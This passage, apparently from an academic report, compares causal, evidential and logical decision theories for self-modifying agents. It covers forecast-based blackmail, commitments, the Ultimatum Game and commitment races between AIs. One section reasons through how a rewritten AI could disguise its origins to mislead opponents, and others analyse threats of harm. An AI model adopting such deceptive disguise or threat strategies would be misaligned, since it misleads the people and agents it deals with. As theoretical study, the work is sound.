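All three rows are part of the rewritten agent's *residual exposure*, the losses it can still suffer from threats and commitments after the rewrite. The argument against leaving the repair to the agent concerns only forecast-based commitments and pending threats, because those are the only cases in which a different theory would have kept the $100 million. Blind commitments don't count against CDT, since every agent loses to them.

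*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* describes a game in which a player can threaten to press a button marked Nuke unless the other cooperates. It argues that nobody would bother to threaten a rock, because players only set up such a threat if they predict that the other will give in. This suggests testing whether the threatener would have made the same commitment if the victim had been a rock. The fanatic would have, and the researcher would not.

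The zeros in the table are for an agent that followed LDT from the start. A CDT agent that finds a forecast-based virus already running can't get a zero by switching to LDT on the spot. If it switches for a reason the researcher couldn't have foreseen, it refuses to pay and loses $150 million. If the researcher could foresee everything, the presence of the virus means that the agent will pay. A different theory could have avoided the loss only if it had been part of the code the researcher read.

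In practice a victim may see only a virus and a demand, and not know which kind of commitment it faces. Let *u* be the chance of meeting a fanatic and *v* the chance of meeting a researcher who would threaten only agents that pay. Always paying costs 100(*u* + *v*) on average, and always refusing costs 150*u*. An LDT agent that can't tell the two apart should therefore refuse unless fanatics are more than twice as common as researchers.

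Paying can become the better policy when the demand is small compared with the harm. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer whose program will publish a secret unless the victim sends $1,000. Publication would cost the victim and the blackmailer $1,000,000 each. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse, a policy of refusing loses $900 on average and a policy of paying loses $1,000, so the LDT agent refuses. At an error rate of 0.11% (the paper prints 0.011%, evidently a misplaced decimal), refusing loses $1,100 and the LDT agent pays. When the demand is a thousandth of the harm, refusing is therefore better only if the error rate is below 0.1%. Such errors have the same effect as blind commitments, since they bring threats to agents that would never have paid.

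A CDT agent may also be able to influence a pending threat causally, unlike a forecast-based commitment. It can only pay or suffer once the virus is out, but while the researcher is still deciding, it may be able to affect the decision, for instance by letting the researcher see its new code.

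## Which earlier predictions and commitments escape the rewrite?

Letting the researcher see the new code can help only if the researcher's decision might still change in response. A rewritten agent therefore has to know its *cutoff*, the line between the predictions and commitments it treats as open to its influence and those it treats as fixed. So far this report has marked the line with a time of day, 7am, and Soares and Fallenstein likewise speak of problems that began before or after the rewrite. A CDT agent doesn't calculate with clock times, though they are a useful shorthand. It treats some forecasts as fixed even though other agents make them years after the rewrite.

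### Causes, not clock times

When a CDT agent chooses a new rule, it considers what that choice would change. A forecast is open if a different rule would have led to a different forecast, and fixed otherwise. Timing matters only because nothing the agent writes at 7am can affect what happened at 6am. Many things that happen after 7am don't depend on what it wrote either. Arbital makes the same distinction, based on whether Omega's knowledge of the successor is "causally downstream" of the moment when the CDT agent first wrote the new code.

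A forecast downstream of the rewrite depends on what the agent writes only if the content of the rewrite reaches the threatener, not just the fact that it happened. Suppose a server log shows the researcher that the agent replaced its code at 7am, but not what it wrote. The researcher goes back to the old code to work out what such an agent would have written. The resulting forecast is loosely an effect of the rewrite, since the researcher wouldn't have made it without the log entry. But it would be the same whether the agent had written "pay" or "refuse", so an agent choosing between those two treats it as fixed.

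The 6am scan is the simplest example of a fixed forecast, as long as Omega never revises it. If Omega planned to scan the agent again at 8am and correct the contents of the box, the forecast would be open and the agent would take one box.

In retro blackmail, the forecast and the threat may both come long after the rewrite, but the rewrite can't change them either, because they rest on a snapshot of the original code. A researcher with both an old snapshot and access to the running system could reach the same conclusion from either, and the agent's answer would depend on which one the researcher had used. A rewritten CDT agent therefore has a practical reason to investigate where a threatener got its information, since identical demands backed by equally accurate forecasts can call for different answers.

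If the researcher has the snapshot and also checks the current code, the agent's best choice depends on what the researcher does with the extra evidence. As before, let *r* be the agent's probability that the old code would lead the researcher to expect payment. A cautious researcher releases the virus only if both the old code and the new code point to payment. Refusing then costs nothing, because new code that refuses prevents the release, while paying costs $100*r* million, so the agent should refuse. A reckless researcher releases the virus if *either* version points to payment. Refusing then costs $150*r* million, and paying costs the full $100 million because new code that pays is enough to trigger the release. Refusing is better only if *r* is below two thirds. If the researcher reads the new code out of curiosity but acts only on the snapshot, the case is the same as retro blackmail.

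The cautious researcher seems the more likely of these characters, because someone who has just read code that won't pay stands to lose $150 million by releasing the virus anyway. So an agent that knows a threatener will check its code usually has good reason to treat the threat as not yet settled, even if the threatener also has an old copy of the code.

### Copies and distant agents

A single problem can have parts on both sides of the cutoff. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) describes a game between one person and nineteen atom-by-atom copies that Omega will make of them. Each of the twenty players can either give every other player $2,000 or take $5,000. The person cares only about their own money and has a book on how to commit to any action by self-hypnosis. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, the person does better by committing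 to give before the copying, because everyone then gets $38,000 instead of $5,000.

Suppose instead that Omega made some of the copies last night, before the person had read the book. Committing now has no effect on those. If Omega will make *m* more copies tonight, the commitment brings in $2,000 × *m* and costs $5,000, so a CDT agent commits if *m* is at least 3. The agent has to consider whether Omega makes each copy before or after the commitment, because the problem as a whole doesn't fall on either side.

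Oesterheld is mainly interested in agents too far away for anyone here ever to affect. He argues that people should give some weight to these agents' values, since similar reasoners elsewhere are then more likely to do the same. A CDT agent's self-modification doesn't lead it to cooperate in this way, because the change covers only copies and models made from its future self, and the inhabitants of a distant galaxy weren't made that way. Oesterheld allows that a weaker version of the cooperation survives if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, presumably because some branches split off after the rewrite and contain the rewritten agent.

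Threats work the same way over shorter distances. Suppose a threatener four light years away has the agent's original code, and the agent broadcasts its new code on the day it rewrites itself. The agent treats whatever the threatener decides during the next four years as fixed, because no signal from the rewrite can have reached the threatener. A threat sent just before the broadcast arrives takes another four years to reach the agent, so the agent could still be receiving such threats eight years after repairing itself. Once the broadcast arrives, a threatener who listens to it is in the same position as one who checks the current code.

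A cutoff based on time has no definite meaning here. According to relativity, if two events are so far apart that light from one couldn't arrive before the other happened, observers moving relative to each other can disagree about which came first. But they all agree on which events a signal from the rewrite could have reached.

### An evidential agent's cutoff

For an EDT agent, binding itself today can be evidence that a forecast made last week was favorable, as long as the agent hasn't learned what the forecast was. Which earlier forecasts escape the rewrite therefore depends on what the agent knows.

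Oesterheld illustrates the difference with counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicted that the agent would pay after tails. Suppose Omega based its prediction on a scan from last week, the coin has already landed, and the agent doesn't know the result.

An EDT agent would bind itself to pay if it could, because doing so is strong evidence that last week's scan showed a payer. To that agent, the commitment looks worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. A CDT agent would not bind itself, because nothing it does now can change last week's scan. It expects the same winnings from heads either way, so the commitment only adds a 50% chance of losing $100, and it would pay up to $50 to avoid being bound. If Omega were going to scan it tomorrow instead, the CDT agent would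 bind itself too.

Oesterheld favors binding in both versions. A defender of the CDT agent will answer that committing after the scan is an attempt to manage the news about a prediction Omega has already made. This repeats the disagreement about Newcomb's problem and gives neither side a new argument, but agents on the two sides would write different code.

They would also respond differently to retro blackmail. The EDT agent expects to face the virus with probability *x* if it accepts the patch and *y* if it declines. Accepting costs $150*x* million on average and declining costs $100*y* million, so it accepts if *x* is less than two thirds of *y*. With a perfect predictor working from the same code, *x* is close to 0 and *y* is close to 1, so the agent accepts. A CDT agent uses the same probability for both options, so it never meets this condition.

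Self-modification also helps an EDT agent with Soares and Fallenstein's scandal letter, where paying would prove that there is no scandal. An agent that will pay loses $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal, when the letter comes, and $150 million in the other 0.4%, for an expected loss of $100.2 million. An agent that will refuse loses money only if there is a scandal, so it expects to lose $0.6 million. Before any letter arrives, an EDT agent would therefore pay up to $99.6 million for a way to make itself refuse. It would do this even if the researcher was working from an old copy of its code.

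All of this has to happen before the agent learns too much. Suppose an EDT agent reads the news before its programmers let it edit its own code, and learns that the virus is out and only a payment will stop it. The probability of facing the virus is now 1 whether or not the agent takes the patch, so it declines the patch and pays, just as a CDT agent would.

The thought "if I refuse, then the researcher will have foreseen it" doesn't rescue an agent that knows the virus is live, because the agent will take its own refusal as evidence that the researcher made a mistake. Arbital explains the same reasoning using Parfit's Hitchhiker. A selfish driver who is very good at detecting lies finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift in return for $1,000 on arrival. An EDT agent that has reached town is certain that it got the lift, so if it imagines refusing to pay, it concludes that the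 driver misread its face, not that it is still in the desert.

*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that an EDT agent needs to fully understand the situation and have a chance to commit before it learns the crucial fact. A general rewrite eases the first requirement, because the agent can adopt a method for handling situations it hasn't thought of yet, but it still needs a chance to commit before learning the fact.

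Even information about other people's choices can harm an EDT agent. In another of Oesterheld's stories, a player in the giving game is about to post a card marked "cooperate" when a postal worker with a nearly flawless record reveals that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. The player's own choice is now no longer much evidence about what the others will choose, so an EDT agent switches to "defect". Nearly all the others defect because the postal worker has told them something similar. Oesterheld concludes that "lack of knowledge is evidential power". An EDT agent that hasn't yet made a binding commitment may therefore have good reason to avoid such information.

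Ignorance isn't enough either. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* describes Alice and Bob, who each choose a successor for a game in which each successor can pay $1 to send the other $10. Alice can deploy a program that always keeps its dollar or an updateless evidential agent. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will deploy an updateless evidential agent too, in which case the two agents would almost certainly act alike. Her agent would therefore cooperate, because cooperating looks worth 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 to it. But Alice thinks that her choice of successor is no evidence about Bob's choice or about what either successor will do. Deploying the cooperator would cost her a dollar, so she deploys the program that keeps it.

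Finnveden assumes that agents neither observe nor predict one another. He concludes that an EDT agent wants its successor to cooperate on the basis of the parent's correlations with other agents at the moment of the rewrite, not the successor's own. He adds that the parent would want the successor to keep investigating whose choices the parent's choice was evidence about. A rewritten CDT agent instead wants to know which forecasts its new code affected.

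The table compares the three ways of deciding which earlier predictions and commitments escape the rewrite. The last column assumes that the EDT agent's choice is evidence about what the other agent does.

| Case | By the clock | CDT agent | EDT agent that can still bind itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier forecast, never revised | Before the rewrite | Fixed | Open until it learns the forecast |
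| Later forecast from an old snapshot | After | Fixed | Open until it learns the forecast |
| Threatener with a snapshot who also checks the new code | After | Open if the check can change the decision | Open until it learns the decision |
| Distant agent that no signal can reach | No definite answer | Fixed | Open until it learns the decision |
| Irrevocable threat that the agent already knows about | Before | Fixed | Fixed |

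### Moving a threat across the line

A CDT agent can't change an old snapshot, but it can sometimes give the person who holds the snapshot newer evidence. In retro blackmail, the agent expects to lose $50*r* million from the patch alone. It expects to gain $100*r* million if the patch comes with convincing proof, because a cautious researcher who sees the proof won't release the virus.

The proof doesn't have to be certain to work. Let *s* be the chance that it reaches the researcher in time and convinces them. If the agent patches itself and sends the proof, it expects to lose 150*r*(1 − *s*), in millions, compared with 100*r* if it does neither. Doing both is better whenever *s* is more than one third.

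If *s* is above one third, the patch looks better for every value of *r* except 0, where the two options are equal. Any doubt about what the instance in the researcher's hands would do counted against the patch without the proof, but now counts in its favour. That instance faces the same calculation, so it can be expected to accept the patch too. A researcher who reads only the old code can foresee this and has no reason to release the virus, even if the agent's message gets lost. This reasoning assumes that sending the proof costs almost nothing, because an agent that became almost sure it was safe would have little reason to spend money on proving it.

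An announcement doesn't prove that an agent won't pay, since an agent that intends to pay has just as much reason to make it. The researcher needs evidence that would have been different if the agent had written different code. Arbital gives programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain, as one example of agents whose code others can come to know. It also describes FairBot, a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself before FairBot reads its code has an ordinary causal reason to become a program that provably cooperates, because doing so gets it a payoff of 2 instead of 1. It has no such reason if FairBot will read a copy of the code from before the rewrite.

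Sometimes a predictor can detect a commitment without reading the agent's code. The driver in the desert reads the hitchhiker's face. If, after the lorry stops but before the driver decides, the hitchhiker can commit to paying $1,000, the commitment may show in their face and save their life.

The proof also has to cover the part of the agent that decides about future rewrites, or the researcher will expect the agent to delete its refusal once the virus is live.

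The proof has to arrive before the threat becomes irrevocable, which may be later than when someone makes it. In the blackmail stories, the two moments coincide because only a payment can stop the virus after its release. If the researcher could still disarm a running virus, proof that the agent won't pay would give the researcher a reason to do so, to avoid losing $150 million. So a CDT agent that discovers a live threat should find out whether anyone can still call it off before deciding whether to pay.

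Visibility also matters in Finnveden's example. He notes that if Alice and Bob could each see what the other deployed, Alice would do much better with the updateless agent than with the program that keeps its dollar. Her choice could then causally affect what Bob's successor does.

An agent often won't know who has its original code, so it can't send them proof directly. It can instead publish the proof where anyone planning a threat would likely look first. By the calculation above, it should then refuse even threateners who claim to have worked from the original code, if it thinks the proof had a better than one in three chance of reaching them and changing their minds.

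## Can a threatener profit by foreseeing the rewrite?

Proof that an agent won't give in helps only against threateners who will change their plans when they see the proof. In 2018, Yudkowsky argued that a well-informed opponent would do better to ignore it. If he is right, a CDT agent will itself build successors that give in, so such an opponent can take almost everything from them without ever having a copy of the original code.

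### Ten dollars to divide

Yudkowsky's example is the Ultimatum Game, which two players play once. The Proposer offers a split of $10 and the Responder accepts or refuses it. If the Responder refuses, neither gets anything. Arbital's article *Ultimatum Game* compares this to haggling over a used car worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer. Any price in between leaves both better off, but a buyer who credibly refuses to pay more than $5,300 is in effect offering the seller $1 out of $10.

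A CDT Responder accepts a single cent, because the Proposer has already made the offer and a cent is more than nothing. A CDT Proposer who is certain that the Responder will refuse anything below $9.99 offers $9.99 and keeps a cent. An LDT agent can exploit both facts. The article uses whole dollars, so its LDT agent gets $9 in either role. When the CDT agent is the Proposer, it simulates the LDT agent's answer to every offer from $1 to $9, finds that the LDT agent accepts only $9, and offers that.

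All this assumes that each player knows the other's code. Cohen had asked whether a CDT agent couldn't foresee the danger and replace itself with something unexploitable before any frightening opponent appeared. Yudkowsky said no, because the CDT agent predicts that the LDT agent will keep refusing offers below $9.99 from any successor, and sees no way to change that through its choice of successor. A successor that offers $9.99 will get a cent, while one that insists on an even split will get nothing. The CDT agent therefore builds the one that offers $9.99, and later generations repeat the calculation.

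The CDT agent's behavior here follows from the rule that Soares and Fallenstein derived, because the new agent works around any refusal that the rewrite can't affect. The opponent's behavior is less well supported. *Ultimatum Game* sketches how an LDT agent that reasons by formal proof would come to refuse low offers from a CDT agent whose code it knows. Yudkowsky only asserts that the refusal would extend to successors that don't exist yet. When Christopher Leong asked him for a paper on how LDT agents could carry out the exploit, Yudkowsky pointed him to the general material on logical decision theories.

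### Who counts as a descendant?

The opponent's refusal has to apply to the successor whatever the successor is like. If the opponent instead reads the successor's code and makes its demand only if the successor will give in, the CDT agent has an ordinary causal reason to build a successor that won't. To remove that reason, the opponent must either treat all agents alike or choose its victims by something the rewrite can't change, such as their descent.

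Cohen had already objected that a policy against everything that comes after a CDT agent would apply to everyone, and he later tried two narrower definitions of descent. Under the first, the opponent targets only later agents with values like those of an earlier CDT agent, which still includes any AI with human values. Under the second, it targets agents that a CDT agent made on purpose, agents that those agents made on purpose, and so on. A single causal reasoner among an AI's developers, or among their ancestors, could then be enough to make the AI a target. Giving an AI a better decision theory wouldn't protect it under any of these definitions. Cohen thought it more likely that competent agents don't adopt such policies.

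Yudkowsky replied that ancestry is irrelevant, which solves this problem, and that taking everything from Son-of-CDT is as easy as taking everything from CDT. But the opponent still has to learn which algorithm it faces. If it learns this by examining the successor, the CDT agent can avoid the demand by writing a different algorithm. His argument works only if the opponent recognises the successor and is also indifferent to what the CDT agent writes, and he doesn't explain how both can be true.

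An opponent could do this with older information. It might know from a developer's announcement that a certain system reasons causally, and resolve to refuse fair offers from whatever replaces that system. It would not need a general definition of a descendant, or the original code that the researcher in retro blackmail uses to make the forecast. But Cohen points out that a CDT agent can create a successor indirectly, on another computer or years later. An opponent targeting one system's replacements would have to trace all of these successors.

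### Hiding one's origins

Linda Linsefors objected in the same discussion that Yudkowsky was assuming the opponent knows the successor's history. She argued that, with the right changes to its own code, a successor could escape exploitation by pretending it had always followed something like LDT, or by leaving the opponent unsure whether it had.

Doubt about whether the successor will give in can be enough to deter the opponent. Suppose the opponent meets an agent of unknown origin, thinks it will give in with probability *h*, and expects any agent that won't give in to agree to an even split. Demanding $9.99 then has an expected value of $9.99 × *h* for the opponent, while asking for $5 yields $5. The demand is worth making only if *h* is above 50.05%, so the successor only needs the opponent to think that it is about as likely to hold out as to give in.

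A CDT agent has a reason to disguise its successor if the opponent makes its demand only of agents it believes to be descendants. The refusal may be fixed, but the agent can still change the evidence about who the successor is. Disguise conflicts with publishing one's code, because the code of Son-of-CDT contains its cutoff, and an exception for everything before 7am on a particular day is a strong hint about its origins. An opponent that looks for the exception therefore gives the CDT agent a causal reason to leave it out. By its own reckoning, the agent would lose something against predictors with early scans, but it would accept that loss if it expected to save more by passing for an LDT agent.

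Opponents can respond by treating secrecy as suspicious. Agents that have always followed LDT will prove it if they can, so an agent without proof is probably hiding something. A superintelligent opponent might try to reconstruct the original code by simulating the universe up to the moment someone wrote it. But quantum events appear to be random, so the simulation would produce a great many histories, and the opponent would still have to work out which one it lives in.

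### Who moves first?

A CDT agent may gain nothing from being able to commit first. Suppose it can rewrite itself in January so that it never gives up more than $5, and its opponent doesn't exist until June. An opponent that read the new code in June and adjusted to it would settle for $5. But in January the CDT agent forecasts an LDT opponent that will refuse anything below $9.99 whatever code it finds, so it doesn't write the tough rule. The opponent refuses because it treats the January forecast as depending on its own policy. The CDT agent doesn't treat the opponent's forecasts of it that way, so it gets no benefit from its five-month lead.

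This works only if the January agent can forecast an opponent that nobody has built yet. If it can't, the opponent's policy can't influence what the agent writes. The agent may then write the tough rule to influence other opponents who will read its code, and an LDT opponent that meets the rewritten agent gains nothing by refusing $5. A CDT agent with poor foresight could therefore do better than one with good foresight.

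This gives agents a reason to commit before they learn too much about each other. *The Commitment Races problem* warns that agents that choose entirely by expected consequences will want to commit as soon as possible, sometimes with disastrous results. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AIs, gives an example in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either sees that the other has.

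Suppose one of these AIs expects to get 40% if it waits. If it locks in, it gets 60% if the other sees its commitment in time and gives way, and nothing otherwise. If the chance that the other does so is *z*, locking in is worth 60% × *z* on average, so the AI should lock in if *z* is above two thirds. Both AIs could easily believe, wrongly, that *z* is that high. They could instead promise to withdraw their demands if the demands conflict, but the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that an AI might avoid such a promise for fear that the other would exploit it by demanding more.

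A rewritten CDT agent can enter this kind of race on equal terms with an LDT agent if neither knew anything about the other before the rewrite. Each then treats the other's forecasts as something it can influence, and each wants the other to have to accept its refusal. *Ultimatum Game* says that nobody has formally derived what two LDT agents would do in this situation. Yudkowsky's claim that the CDT side always loses therefore doesn't apply to opponents that first learn about the agent from its new code.

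### Being believed

A refusal can't influence what the CDT agent builds unless the agent knows about the refusal. In principle, the agent could lend the opponent a tamper-proof recorder, and the opponent could rewrite itself with the recorder running and hand it back as proof. But a CDT agent that lends out a recorder knows the opponent's rewrite is coming and can rewrite itself first, which would help if the opponent were still willing to adjust.

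The CDT agent might also not look at its opponent's commitment. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) contrasts games in which one player always sees the other's commitment with games in which a player can pay to simulate the other, who doesn't know whether it is being simulated. If the agent offers an even $5 split without looking and the opponent refuses, the opponent gets nothing. Discovering beforehand that the opponent insists on $9.99 would gain the agent at most one cent, so it would hardly pay for a simulation to learn that. It might still run one in the hope of finding an opponent that would accept less than $5.

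An agent that looks at its opponent may still be unsure of what it sees. Let *w* be the agent's probability that the opponent would really refuse an even split. Holding out for $5 is worth $5 × (1 − *w*) on average, and giving in to a demand for $9.99 is worth a cent, so the agent gives in only if *w* is above 99.8%. Smaller demands are easier to enforce because the agent keeps more by giving in. If the opponent demands $6, the agent keeps $4 by giving in, and should do so if *w* is above 20%.

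The balance changes when the opponent threatens real harm. In Arbital's version of the nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, the second player sees the first player's move and can answer with a strike that costs each of them $100. An LDT second player strikes if the first player defects, and defects if the first player cooperates. A CDT first player that foresees this cooperates and gets nothing, while the LDT player gets $3. Defecting would gain the first player $1 if the threat is a bluff and lose it $100 if the threat is real, so it should give in if it thinks there is more than about a 1% chance that the threat is real.

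The table also gives the opponent's side of each case. It assumes that the opponent could otherwise have had an even split of the $10, or $1 from mutual defection in the nuclear game, and that it always carries out its refusal or threat.

| Demand | Victim should give in if the chance that the opponent means it is above | Demand pays if the chance that the victim gives in is above |
|---|---|---|
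| $9.99 of $10 | 99.8% | 50.1% |
| $9 of $10 | 80% | 55.6% |
| $6 of $10 | 20% | 83.3% |
| Cooperate or suffer a nuclear strike | 1% | 98.1% |

Yudkowsky's $9.99 is thus the demand that a CDT agent has least reason to meet. A victim will give in to the nuclear threat even if it barely believes it, but the opponent has to be almost certain that the victim will give in, because it would lose as much from a single strike as it could gain from dozens of successful threats. If a successor can make the opponent even 2% doubtful that it descends from a CDT agent, and so that it will give in, the threat becomes unprofitable.

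The last column also shows how often a successor could give in without making the demand worthwhile. *Ultimatum Game* recommends offering $9 at most 55% of the time to a robot that rejects anything less, which leaves the robot with an average of $4.95. The advice applies only if someone designed the robot to make such demands. A farmer, for example, has no reason to refuse a harvest because the field yields an "unfair" amount of grain. A CDT agent would adopt this rule for opponents that will read its new code. Against an opponent whose refusal is already fixed, the agent considers only the cost of holding out, which averages 45 cents for a demand of $9 and about half a cent for a demand of $9.99.

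## Can a more refined causal theory close the gap?

Son-of-CDT is the rule a CDT agent would write for itself. A philosopher who wants to keep causal reasoning can instead change the theory the agent starts with. The agent might choose whole plans, or judge its acts from its earliest beliefs. It might use a different causal diagram, or keep CDT as it is and become less sure of its place in the scenario. Retro blackmail is a good test of all these proposals. In that case, the researcher holds the agent's original code, and after the theft the agent may install a patch that makes it refuse to pay.

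### Choosing plans instead of acts

An agent could follow Soares and Fallenstein's updateless version of CDT from its first day, without having to rewrite itself. It would refuse ordinary counterfactual blackmail even after observing a live virus. In a sense, they say, such an agent acts as if it couldn't tell a real virus from one that the researcher is only imagining.

The drawback is that the agent sometimes ignores what it can see. If the researcher mistakenly releases the virus anyway, the agent loses $150 million when it could have lost only $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein think this drawback is worth accepting, because an agent that chooses policies can always imitate one that acts on its observations, but the reverse isn't true.

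The rule is still entirely causal, so it fails at retro blackmail. No policy the agent adopts, even on its first day, can alter a copy of its original code. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent must both choose policies and count logical connections as well as causal ones.

### Judging from one's earliest beliefs

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's loss in Satan's Apple on her inability to bind herself. In a passage that Meacham quotes, they write that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". Meacham generalizes this into the Binding Principle: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory.

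That excuse doesn't apply to retro blackmail. The patch there is a binding act that the agent can take for free, but under CDT the agent should decline to take it. Meacham makes the same point with a predictor who fills Newcomb's boxes before the chooser is born. Even a causal decision-maker with a perfect ability to bind itself can't influence that prediction, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

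Meacham rejects the Binding Principle in any case. He argues that a problem in which Eve can bind herself differs from the one she faces, and that doing well in the first does not excuse doing badly in the second. He compares the principle to excusing a theory's bad results because they arise only for agents without a coin to toss, when a coin, like omniscience, is just something it would be nice to have.

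His alternative, cohesive decision theory, tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do at the start, whether or not it ever had the chance. Let S be a strategy that assigns an act to every decision problem, where a problem consists of the agent's beliefs at the time, its values and its options. The value of S is:

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

Here w ranges over the ways the world might be, iu(w) is how much the agent initially values w, and ic(w : S) is its initial probability for w on the supposition that it follows S. In the causal version of the theory, this supposition is causal, while in the evidential version, ic(w : S) is the ordinary conditional probability of w given S. S can prescribe different acts for different beliefs, but the agent chooses S without using what it has learned.

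Meacham considers several readings of "initial". An agent's first actual beliefs seem an arbitrary choice, so he prefers the beliefs it ought to have if it had no evidence at all. This may look like a way to close the gap, since an agent without evidence doesn't know that anyone has stolen its code. But ignorance of the theft is not influence over it. Suppose the agent's initial probability that a researcher will hold the original code and offer it the patch is *c*, and that in such a case the researcher's instance would decline the patch with probability *r*. A strategy of accepting the patch loses 150*rc* million dollars on the causal reckoning, and a strategy of declining it loses 100*rc* million. Going back to earlier beliefs makes *c* smaller and leaves declining ahead. (The evidential version would accept, but it gives up the causal criterion.)

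Cohesive decision theory has a drawback even in the cases it handles well. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes there. Under the theory, she should go to the bar, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

In a footnote he sketches a bolder extension that assigns a strategy to every possible agent and picks the whole assignment that is best by the deciding agent's values. If the researcher's instance counts as an agent, this version does cover it. But it covers too much, because the best assignment also has the researcher leave the virus alone whatever the agent does, so it no longer matters whether the agent takes the patch.

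### Wishing to have been bound

Orthodox causal theorists object to cohesive decision theory because they deny that an agent should act as though it had bound itself, even if it would have been glad to do so.

Schwarz makes this point in *On Functional Decision Theory* with a blackmail victim who can escape ruin by paying one dollar. The blackmailer is extremely reliable, but not infallible, at predicting who will refuse, so even someone disposed to refuse might be threatened, and refusing would then only bring ruin. Schwarz accepts that an engineer building an agent for a lifetime of such encounters should consider how its character will affect the threats it meets. But the engineer chooses before any threat exists and has options the victim lacks.

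In *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, Burgess (2012) makes the related point that a person can have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it.

The orthodox side can use Meacham's own argument against him. If the problems with and without binding are different, the right answer to one need not be the right answer to the other. Meacham would reply that he doesn't derive his rule from the binding case. He thinks a decision rule is justified to the extent that it gives intuitively correct answers, and that his does so in several places where standard theory doesn't. The dispute then depends on whether refusing to pay is intuitively correct, and Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

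The orthodox reply explains why an agent should pay once the virus is out, but it doesn't repair the agent and isn't meant to. The vengeful CDT agent that Schwarz would build is better protected. If it would accept an extra loss of more than $50 million rather than give in, it would refuse to pay, and a researcher who foresaw that would leave it alone. But the vengefulness has to be in the original code. An agent without it would decline to acquire it after the theft, for the same reason it declines the patch. A vengeful agent also loses $150 million instead of $100 million to a fanatic who would have released the virus against anyone.

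### Putting the decision into the diagram

In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) reports that he had been an ardent two-boxer since 1976. Two-boxers usually explain why they end up poorer by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality, but he came to think this sounded self-pitying. He now argues that CDT itself recommends taking one box, provided the causal diagram shows the decision separately from the act.

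He introduces the idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 for intending, by midnight, to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of sickness and no lasting harm. The money depends only on a brain scan at midnight that checks for the intention. By noon the person will have no reason to drink, so it seems nobody who foresees this can honestly form the intention.

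Spohn draws two diagrams of the situation. In one, the person decides at noon, so the decision affects only the drinking, and the rational decision is not to drink. In the other, the person decides before midnight, and that single decision causes both the scanner's reading and the act. Deciding to drink then earns the person $10,000 and causes some nausea, so CDT recommends it. Being decided, in Spohn's sense, includes refusing to reconsider, so someone who expects to decide again at noon hasn't yet decided.

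Spohn treats Newcomb's problem the same way. If the decision to take one box causes both the prediction and the act, a causal decision-maker should decide on one box. A simpler diagram that leaves out the decision has an arrow from the act back to the earlier prediction. He says this arrow reflects the omitted common cause, not backward causation.

Spohn compares two stories about smoking to show that he hasn't drifted into evidential decision theory. In the first, which is the smoking lesion puzzle with a gene in place of the lesion, someone who wants to smoke should do so. In the second, the desire to smoke itself causes cancer by some route that doesn't involve smoking. A rational person who knew this wouldn't have the desire, and so wouldn't smoke. Both stories involve only ordinary causal relations.

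Retro blackmail resembles the first story. The original code causes both the researcher's forecast and the agent's decision about the patch, but the decision comes after the theft and has no causal influence on the researcher. In 1982, Ellery Eells drew a diagram with this structure for Newcomb's problem, in which an unknown earlier factor causes both the decision and the prediction. Spohn agrees with Eells that taking both boxes is right if that diagram is correct. By the same reasoning, the agent should decline the patch.

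Spohn has a way to resist this. He suggests that someone facing Newcomb's boxes may be discovering that they were committed to one box all along, simply by being rational, rather than making a decision. This is less strange for a program, because its conclusion about the patch already follows from the code it has had since its first day. If we count that early commitment as the decision, it came before the theft and caused both the researcher's forecast and the agent's answer. On this view, accepting costs nothing and declining costs $100 million, so the agent accepts.

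But which decision the code contained depends on how the programmers built the agent to think about its own decisions. An agent that uses Eells's diagram concludes that it should decline, so it was committed to declining all along. An agent that uses Spohn's diagram concludes the opposite and is equally right about itself. The repair therefore has to be in place before anyone copies the code. Spohn concedes that being committed without ever having considered the matter may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, though not of his account of the toxin puzzle.

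Viger, Hoefer and Viger reach one-boxing in a similar way. They argue that a rational person's intentions and other mental states are coherent over time, and they compare a decision to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through after the ball has gone. This coherence gives the choice and the prediction a common cause. Such coherence is plausible in people, but a program that can rewrite itself may lack it. Its earlier states would then be a poor guide to its later choices unless they also showed how it would rewrite itself.

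### Am I the forecast?

A CDT agent might also accept the patch if it isn't sure it is the real agent. A researcher who runs the original code to see what it does creates a simulated agent that faces the same choice and has the same thoughts about it. An agent with those thoughts can therefore ask whether it is in the real world or in the researcher's computer.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study how far this idea can go. A policy is *ex ante* optimal if it is the best one judged before any observation. In Newcomb's problem, that policy is to take one box. As in Neal's exception, CDT can recommend it to an agent that might be the predictor's simulation. If the agent gives this a probability of 0.5, taking one box is better in expectation by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

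Their general definition starts with a theory of self-locating belief, X, which is a rule for how confident an agent should be that it occupies each position in a story. A policy π here is a set of probabilities for the available acts. The causal value of an act *a* is:

V(*a*) = Σ P<sub>X</sub>(s | π) × U(*a* at s, π everywhere else)

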